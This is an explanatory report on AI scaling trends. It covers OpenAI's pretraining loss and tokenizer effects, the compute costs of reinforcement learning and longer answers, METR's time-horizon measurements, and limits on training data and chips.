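If the measurements are sound, the series fits the second explanation of the pause better. Loss fell when OpenAI built a larger model in GPT-4.5, rose when it went back to using less compute, and fell again once it had invested more in pretraining. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the view that pretraining had reached its limit in 2024. But the sceptics were right that, for more than two years, pretraining contributed very little to the improvement of OpenAI's main models.

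### Whether the shape is real

Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the line is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits there is little held-out data.

One known complication is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one called cl100k, and GPT-4o introduced another, o200k, with about twice as many entries in its vocabulary. A larger vocabulary usually divides the same text into fewer, longer tokens, and each of those is harder to predict. Suppose a file of 4,000 bytes makes 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer, and a model's loss is 0.91 per token, or 910 in total. If the new tokenizer makes only 950 tokens of that file, a model that predicts the text exactly as well has a loss of

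910 / 950 ≈ 0.96.

The newer model would look worse even if only the tokenizer had changed. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the switch would have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, making that stretch look flatter than it was. The switch could not have caused the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested reporting bits per byte, which removes the problem:

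bits per byte = (loss per token × tokens) / (bytes × ln 2).

In the example, both tokenizers give 910 / (4,000 × 0.693), or 0.33 bits per byte. OpenAI's post has no figures in this unit.

The test set's narrowness matters more than its size. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2, an average over 100,000 independent tokens has a standard error of 2/√100,000, or about 0.006. Neighbouring tokens in a program are not independent, so the real error would be larger, but much of it cancels when two models are compared, because every model was scored on the same test. A fall of 0.15 since GPT-4 is unlikely to be chance unless the test is tiny.

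A single company's code, though, is a small part of what a model has to predict. If OpenAI put more code into its training text in 2026, as a company selling coding tools might, the loss on this test would fall faster than the loss on ordinary prose. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine-learning educator Sebastian Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one source of pretraining gains. The date of the snapshot could matter too, because a model trained on newer text will be more familiar with recent libraries and programming habits.

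A change in the training task could also distort the line. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept that the chart shows "remarkable acceleration", but point out that a company might start training its models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in hidden ones. Its models might then do worse at predicting the next token without being less capable. Their extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be very capable, yet its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives Z a probability of zero and −ln(0) is infinite.

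Microsoft's result is a partial check on OpenAI's figures. Suleyman reported that MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same test set and tokenizer. PYMNTS reports his view that scores from different laboratories are not otherwise directly comparable. Microsoft trained its own model and reached about the same loss as OpenAI had only months before, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's figures fell just because information about its own code had leaked into its training text. The check is not fully independent, since Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and licenses its technology, and it covers only one model.

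### How much of the fall came from scale

Raschka takes the chart as confirmation that pretraining has not plateaued, but he would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. OpenAI plotted loss against date, and parameters, data, compute and methods all changed over the period.

Kaplan's exponent for compute shows how much this leaves open. It was fitted to web text, not code, so the result is only an illustration. If loss falls as C^(−0.05), then going from 0.91 to 0.76 with no improvement in method takes

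(0.91 / 0.76)²⁰ ≈ 37

times the compute. A developer could get the same result with about six times the compute and methods six times as efficient, or with the same compute and methods 37 times as efficient. All three histories would look identical on OpenAI's chart.

Microsoft's model is better evidence because the company disclosed how it was trained. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that Microsoft used 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days, or 608,000 chip-days. The model, which Exame calls MAI-Base-2, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 80 billion of them for each token. Transformer cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of the older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, or about 2.4 million chip-days. A GB200 has roughly eight times the peak speed of an A100 at the same numerical precision. If both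 companies used their chips equally well, Microsoft's run took about twice the compute of GPT-4's, or four times if Microsoft trained at half the precision.

With Kaplan's exponent, doubling the compute would have lowered GPT-4's loss from 0.91 to 0.88, and quadrupling it would have lowered the loss to 0.85. Microsoft reached 0.819. By this rough estimate, better methods and data account for a good part of the improvement over GPT-4, perhaps more than half. If the tokenizer changed and the losses weren't corrected for it, their share would be larger, because GPT-4's loss would have been higher with the new tokenizer. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on leaked figures, an assumption about how well each company used its chips, and an exponent measured on a different kind of text.

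Microsoft also credits its methods. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* reports the company's claim that its pretraining was 4 to 12 times as FLOP-efficient as that of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a competing Chinese model. No one outside Microsoft has confirmed this, and the wide range suggests that the figure depends heavily on the test.

Mixing the two causes is useful for some purposes. Mowshowitz quotes a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who posts as Tenobrus. Tenobrus prefers loss to compute as a measure of progress because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a chart of compute alone would miss. But predicting how much the next tenfold increase in compute will improve models requires separating the effect of more compute from the effect of using it more efficiently, and OpenAI has not published the figures needed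 to do that.

### Loss and overall ability compared

The ECI rose by 27 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the loss of their base models barely changed. The base models of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have about the same loss, but GPT-5.5 scored 21 points higher. Nearly all of these gains must have come from something the loss on OpenAI's code does not measure, chiefly training the models to reason and the extra computation they use when they answer.

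The index rose unevenly over the period. Claude 3 Opus had the highest score in February 2024, at 126.5 points, almost the same as GPT-4's a year before, though the wide interval around GPT-4's score makes the comparison uncertain. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The evidence for a slowdown is therefore stronger for the year after GPT-4 than for autumn 2024, when the headlines appeared and the index had just begun to rise faster.

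In 2026 the two measures diverged again, in the opposite direction. Loss began to fall steeply, but the ECI kept rising at roughly the same rate, gaining 7.8 points in the seven months between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 13 a year. Progress in pretraining may have replaced gains from post-training that were becoming harder to find. The index might also be slow to reflect improvements in base models if its benchmarks do not test the abilities that improved.

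Pachocki explains the mismatch by arguing that pretraining creates latent abilities and later training draws them out, so a base model at GPT-4's level could support years of improvement before the next fall in loss brought something new. This explanation fits the record, but it would also fit many other outcomes. If a model improves without a fall in loss, one can say that later training drew out an existing ability. If loss falls and nothing remarkable follows, the new abilities may not have been found yet. Pachocki accepts that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point as a criticism, saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted it.

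His best evidence is from mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the important results began once it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. The problems were of the same kind before and after, so the timing is more than a coincidence. Mowshowitz objects that everything about the models was improving over that time, so the correlation does not show that the lower loss caused the jump. OpenAI could test this by giving two base models with different losses the same post-training and the same computation per answer, then comparing their results on the same problems. Another difficulty, which PYMNTS attributes to researchers at Google DeepMind, is that a low loss does not prove that a model is accurate. Much of what people write is wrong, and a good predictor of text will predict the mistakes too.

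Later scores continue the rise in the index. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put that model, released in September, at 167. A rise of 14 points a year from GPT-5 would have given about 165, which is within the usual uncertainty of about three points either way. Scores also normally differ slightly between editions, and GPT-4 has 125.8 points in one and 126.2 in another. Epoch changed the index's statistical method on 4 November, so newer scores may not be exactly comparable with older ones. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the two leaders that month. Epoch also tested both models and four others on tasks from its own staff's work, and none of the six met the standard it expects of an employee.

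## Scaling reinforcement learning and answering time

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models improved greatly, although the loss of their base models barely changed. The improvement came mainly from using compute in two other ways. One is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math and coding problems. The other is letting the finished model reason for longer before it answers.

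### Both methods on one problem

Suppose the question is how many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5, but six numbers, such as 15 and 30, are multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 19 − 6 = 46. Someone who forgets to subtract those six gets 52.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a batch of solutions, say 16, which differ because it picks each token at random according to its probabilities. A program compares each final answer with 46 and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. If four are right, the average reward is (4 − 12)/16 = −0.5. A common algorithm then works out how far each attempt was above or below that average:

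advantage = reward − average reward.

The advantage is 1.5 for the right solutions and −0.5 for the wrong ones. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right solutions more probable and those in the wrong solutions less probable. Solutions that subtract the overlap earn more reward, so the model learns to subtract it on similar problems too, without being instructed to. If all 16 solutions are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

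A model can use more compute to answer a question without any change to its parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a bare answer of five tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, and a worked solution of 5,000 tokens takes a thousand times as much. In the longer solution, the model can list the multiples, remove the second 15 and correct its total. A user can also request several separate attempts. If each has a 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 16 is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, but the user still needs a way to tell which attempts are right.

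Neither method lowers pretraining loss, which measures how well the base model predicts text that people wrote. Longer answers do not change the model, and reinforcement learning trains it towards correct answers, which are not always the ones people are most likely to write. Some people forget the overlap and answer 52, so a model that predicts human text well gives that wrong answer a fair probability, while reinforcement learning pushes the probability towards zero.

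### OpenAI's charts and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. In one, accuracy rose with the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and in the other with the compute spent on answering. The points lay close to straight lines on a scale where each step multiplies the compute by ten. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes and did not disclose how it trained the model.

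In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and described its training in detail. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, call this the first comprehensive study of the approach. They report that R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning alone after pretraining, used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) in that stage, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Developers could therefore multiply this kind of training many times over before it added much to the total compute. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3.

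### A scaling curve with a ceiling

The o1 charts did not show how much depended on OpenAI's particular method, or how far the lines would continue. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, studied both questions in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000 for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times, and the researchers recorded the share of attempts that succeeded. They fitted an S-shaped curve to this pass rate:

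R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R is the pass rate after C units of compute, R₀ is the starting rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model has made 91% of its possible gain at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times, so the second tenfold increase adds much less than the first.

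In the largest test, the researchers fitted the S-curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, leaving out the earliest part, and closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. The fitted ceiling was 64.5% whether the fit started at 1,500 or 5,000 GPU-hours. A power law did badly on the same data. When fitted from 1,500 GPU-hours onwards, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, and when fitted from 5,000 onwards, it predicted a ceiling of 74%.

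This is good evidence that stable reinforcement learning is predictable over a short range. The forecast covered only a doubling of compute within a single run, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The contrast with pretraining is also partly due to the use of pass rate, which can't exceed 100%, so its curve must flatten. At high compute, the S-curve has the same shape as a power law with a ceiling.

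The flattening at 64.5% is still informative because more than a third of the attempts were failing. The equation assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, and extra compute in these runs meant repeating the same problems. New problems might raise the ceiling, but the researchers did not test this.

Better methods did raise the performance ceiling. In an early version of the recipe, calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%, a much larger change than the difference of less than two points between repeated runs. Allowing the model to write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but also raised the ceiling. Many other popular adjustments mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better with little compute ended up worse with more, so researchers can pick the wrong method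 from a small trial unless they fit a curve to its results.

### Ord's cost argument

In October 2025, Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning makes poor use of compute and that developers had nearly exhausted its cheap gains. He started from the o1 charts, each of which he judged to cover a hundredfold increase. Answering compute took the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while reinforcement learning took it only from about 33% to 66%. The second line is half as steep, so the same gain needs twice as many tenfold increases:

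100 times the answering compute ≈ 100² = 10,000 times the reinforcement learning.

A later OpenAI chart was roughly consistent with this: the score rose from about 26% to 88% as training increased 10,000-fold. By the same rule, ten times as much reinforcement learning has about the same effect as using three times (√10) as many tokens per answer. Ord found this ratio when he compared o1 with o3. He found it again between o3 and GPT-5, which would fit the rule if OpenAI had given GPT-5 ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3.

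He then estimated how much more compute would be needed for a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which he says took about 100 times the pretraining compute. Two earlier estimates suggest that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times the answering compute. By his calculation, reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases, six instead of three, so the same gain would take about a million times the reinforcement learning compute.

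Reinforcement learning is inefficient partly because the model learns so little from each attempt. In pretraining it gets a correction from every token of the text, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write a solution of 10,000 tokens and learn only whether it was right or wrong. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

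The poor returns from reinforcement learning mattered little while the amounts used were small. The table shows how each tenfold increase affects the total cost of training.

| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining compute | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
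| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2 times |

By Ord's rule, each row brings a similar gain, but the first step raises the cost by 9% and the last multiplies it by more than nine. He thinks o1 and o3 may have been near the top two rows, and xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the third. The rapid progress of 2024 and 2025 was therefore partly a one-time gain from starting at a small scale. Ord expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase in reinforcement learning after GPT-5. After that, he expected progress to continue only through longer answers.

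A developer pays for training once, but pays for the extra tokens in longer answers every time someone uses the model. In one early reasoning model that Ord examined, reinforcement learning somewhat improved answers of the same length, but most of the gain came from letting the model use about 30 times as many tokens.

### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer answers, but disputes how long the extra cost lasts. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given level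 of ability falls five- to tenfold each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

The savings come from training small models on the solutions of large ones, training models to reason more concisely, and improving both chips and the software that runs the models. Epoch AI admits that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained on a larger one's outputs tend to do better on tests than in general use. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress in top scores had depended on using more expensive models.

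Both findings can be true, because a new ability is expensive when it appears and cheap a year later. Falling prices are therefore a good answer to the claim that the high cost is permanent, but they don't make it cheaper to reach an ability for the first time.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why running AI models may cost more: they may use more tokens on the same task, or they may take on larger tasks. If an agent costs ten times as much but does ten hours' worth of human work instead of one, the cost per hour of human work is unchanged. Redwood Research thinks that most recent progress probably did not come from unsustainable spending.

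However, there are signs that extra spending can stop producing gains. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already heavily optimised. The best two improved it by about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that people need about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, and that the models were better value than people only up to budgets of $0 to $3,300. The estimate for people is very uncertain, and stronger models have appeared since.

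Epoch AI's other objection is that Ord's 10,000-fold figure rests on a few points from charts with no numbers on one axis. Better methods could also change the slope. Epoch AI notes that the best recipe in the study by Khatri and colleagues improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, although at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. If OpenAI's line became twice as steep, 100 times the reinforcement learning would match 100 times the answering compute, and Ord's million-fold requirement would shrink to a thousand-fold. The evidence for his exact numbers is therefore weak. The table above does not depend on them, because the cost of another tenfold increase rises steeply at any slope once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget.

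### The length of task that models can finish

METR's series of time horizons is the best-known record of what these methods achieved together. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, and models often finish much faster than people.

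METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs each model about six times on every task and fits the curve

probability of success = σ(a − b ln t),

where t is the human time, σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and a and b are constants for that model. The 50% horizon is the time at which the curve crosses one half, e^(a/b).

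| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | released December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | added to METR's chart in May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon grew 61-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, doubling about every five months. The original study found a doubling every seven months since 2019 and reported that growth may have sped up in 2024, the year o1 appeared. It attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, and better reasoning and tool use. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning would plausibly produce such gains, but the models also differed in pretraining and software, so the series doesn't isolate the effect of either method.

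METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs enough tasks that the model usually fails, but the best models had begun to solve most of the tasks in the suite. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% interval already ran from about 5 to 61 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR's David Rein has stressed how imprecise such estimates are.

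The choice of a 50% success rate also matters. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low standard and that reliability has always been the main weakness of these systems. One important comparison in Metavert's figures supports him. Between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled from 5.9 to 12 hours, while the 80% horizon rose only from 66 to 70 minutes. The newer model succeeded more often on long tasks but was not much more reliable on tasks of about an hour. Marcus also suspects that much of the recent gain came from tools such as code interpreters.

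Other critics question the human times. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls the tasks contrived and the sample of human testers small and biased. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such problems could affect METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to better testers, which could also distort the doubling time.

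The same proportional increase in the time tasks take people can also require different gains in AI ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the growth from GPT-4 to o1 fell within the easier range, so it overstates how much the models improved. Later growth reflects more improvement than its slope on METR's chart suggests.

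METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

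The gap matters because reinforcement learning needs a way to check the result. A program can run code or compare a number with the right answer, but nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice. Naam makes a related argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He reports that models complete far shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than METR's chart implies. He also reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on the chart predicted.

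### Whether these methods replace larger pretraining

The gains continued for a while, as the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 shows. Long reinforcement learning can also partly make up for a model's small size. Khatri and colleagues describe an earlier project, ProRL, in which 16,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning helped a model with only 1.5 billion parameters rival larger ones on some benchmarks and find solution strategies that the base model lacked.

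Their own results suggest that the substitution is limited. When they applied the same recipe to Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token, it beat the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute and had a much higher ceiling. Scout also had a different design, so size may not explain the whole difference, but the starting model clearly mattered. One reason is that, as in the example with 16 solutions, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce until the model sometimes reaches 46. A base model that already does so can start learning at once.

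A better base model can also answer with fewer tokens. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model without letting it write out any reasoning, and roughly estimated its 50% time horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same group had predicted that models would reach about 30 minutes only by the end of the decade. Epoch AI had noticed the same kind of improvement in earlier models and thought that it might require larger models but was not driven by reinforcement learning.

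This is evidence against Ord's suggestion that developers may have lost the ability to turn compute into intelligence rather than just longer thinking. It also fits the steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026. But faster growth in training compute is not the only possible cause. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed most of it to help from AI.

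Reinforcement learning and longer answers are therefore better seen as ways to get more from a base model than as permanent substitutes for improving it. Their first gains took little compute because developers had been using so little on them. Now that reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as pretraining in at least one leading model, developers have to weigh each further increase against using the same compute to train a better base model, which would need less reinforcement learning and fewer tokens to reach the same result.

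## Supplies of data, chips, power and money

Better base models and further reinforcement learning both need large amounts of compute, along with data, chips, power and money. Whether and when one of these inputs becomes a bottleneck depends on how much of it exists and how fast developers' use of it grows. Some limits are hard, meaning that no company can get past them in the time available, however much it spends. More often, a shortage raises the price and slows developers down without stopping them.

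### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. At the time, training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI assumed that a run could last two to nine months and that one company could obtain 10% to 40% of the available chips or power.

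It then estimated the largest training run that each input would allow by 2030. The last column of the table shows how many tenfold increases separate each estimate from about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest publicly known training run.

| Input | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Tenfold increases beyond Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1.6 to 3.6 |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 2.3 to 4.0 |
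| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 2.1 to 5.6 |
| Signal delays inside the run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 3.8 to 5.3 |

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 400 times as much compute as Grok 4's. Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips, and was least certain about data.

Developers were ahead of this schedule in 2025. The largest runs of mid-2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so fourfold annual growth would have given 2 × 10²⁶ a year later, and Grok 4 used more than twice that. But no larger run has become public since, and Transformer reported Josh You's estimate that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would not come before 2027. Starting from Grok 4, the largest run will reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in spring 2029 if compute grows fivefold a year, or in early 2032 if it grows only 2.5-fold.

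### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the stock of public text that people have written with the amount that developers use. In the 2024 revision of the paper, they started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, and the plain text on an average page, about 7,000 bytes. At four bytes per token, this gives

(2.5 × 10¹¹ × 7,000) / 4 ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

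or 440 trillion. Their central estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is too poor to use. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could keep 10% to 40% of it, and that training on the kept text several times could make it equivalent to up to five times as much text. For example, keeping 20% and counting it four times gives 408 trillion tokens. Their forecast uses about 400 trillion of these "effective" tokens.

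The largest training sets of 2024 had around 15 trillion tokens, and sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach the estimated stock of 400 trillion in a little under four years. The full model gives 2028 as the median date and 2026 to 2032 as the likely range. Use grows so quickly that even if the stock were twice the estimate, it would last only about ten months longer.

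The original 2022 version projected that high-quality text, such as books and news, would run out sooner, before 2026, and that lower-quality text would last until between 2030 and 2050. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than hand-picked collections, which made much more of the web useful.

The compute-optimal rule of about 20 tokens per parameter links the stock of text to the size of a run. A model trained on D tokens has D/20 parameters, so

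training compute = 6 × (D / 20) × D = 0.3 × D².

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Share of 400 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4's compute) | 2 trillion | 41 trillion | 10% |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 6.5 trillion | 129 trillion | 32% |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 20 trillion | 408 trillion | 102% |
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 41 trillion | 816 trillion | 204% |

Public text therefore allows about two more tenfold increases, and the 2030 run would need twice as much as there is. These estimates depend heavily on the ratio of tokens to parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with Chinchilla's data at this scale. The 2030 run would need 365 trillion tokens at a ratio of 4, which public text could supply, but more than 1,100 trillion at a ratio of 40. Developers who train smaller models on extra text will run out sooner. Villalobos and colleagues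 expect the text to run out a year earlier, at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, if developers use five times the compute-optimal ratio.

The stock of existing text is a hard limit, but reaching it would not stop progress at once. For a model with 20 trillion parameters trained on all 400 trillion tokens, the published Chinchilla formula implies that ten times the compute would lower the loss by 0.013 if both the model and the text could grow. If only the model could grow, the loss would fall by 0.007, about half as much. These sizes are far outside the range that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, so the figures only illustrate the effect.

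### Ways to stretch the data

Developers can train on the same text more than once instead of collecting more. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that four passes over as little as a quarter of the text could work nearly as well as one pass over all of it. Further passes help less and less, and repetition can add at most the equivalent of three to fifteen times the original text. The figure of 400 trillion tokens already includes some of this gain, so developers cannot count that part again.

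A developer with plenty of compute but little text can also train differently. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tests this with only 200 million tokens. It uses stronger regularization, which discourages a model from memorising repeated text, so the loss keeps falling as the model grows. Averaging the predictions of several independently trained models lowers the loss further. With unlimited compute, the combination would match the baseline with 5.17 times less data. The developer need not keep running all the models, because a single student model trained to imitate them, at an eighth of their combined size, kept 83% of the gain from averaging.

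In compute-optimal training, compute rises with the square of the data, so a saving of that size would make text go about five times as far and support about 27 times the compute. But the experiment used two million times less text than the public stock, and the prediction that the gain persists with more tokens is extrapolated from it.

Images and video are another source. Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and guessed that each image or second is worth 22 tokens of text, or 440 trillion in total. The guess could be far off, since published methods give anything from 2 to 290 tokens. This is one reason Epoch AI's range for data is so wide. It thought that other media might triple the data available, enough for nine times the compute. Villalobos and colleagues concluded instead that the stock of images and video was too small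 to prevent a bottleneck. Neither group could say how much a model learns about reasoning from video.

Private messages and closed social media could raise the total to about 3 quadrillion tokens, but that would delay the shortage by only a year and a half, and using them would seriously breach privacy.

Synthetic data, which is text that AI models write, could expand the supply of training data the most. In 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. But when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models, each generation's text loses some of the variety of human writing and becomes less realistic, a problem called model collapse. Mixing in human text reduces the problem, and so does checking the output. This is why synthetic data has worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check whether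 an answer is right.

Epoch AI also estimated what synthetic data would cost. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with N parameters and has an existing one that took a tenth of the compute. The older model has N/√10 parameters and needs about two operations per parameter to write a token. Earlier work suggested that reasoning with ten times the computation improves a model's output about as much as ten times the training compute. Writing each token of good text would then take

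10 × 2 × N/√10 ≈ 6.3N FLOP,

while training the new model on it takes 6N. Synthetic data would roughly double the cost of a run, which is a rising price and not a hard limit. However, the estimate assumes that careful reasoning makes the text good enough, and Epoch AI knew of no case in which anyone had done this at the scale of a leading model's pretraining.

Paying people to write new training text would be far too expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

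### Chips

Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one company could get a fifth of the world's supply, factories would have to produce about 100 million by 2030 to make that run possible.

In 2024, the bottlenecks in making AI chips were packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that these chips need. Suppliers had already sold nearly all the high-bandwidth memory they would make until 2026. Much of the growth in output came from converting production lines that had made ordinary memory, which left less memory for other computers.

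Supply has still grown faster than the target requires. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the stock tripled in 2025, so about 10 million were added that year. Epoch AI also found that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, makers would sell 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 62 million in 2027, and the total would pass 100 million at the end of 2027.

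Growth has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of chips.

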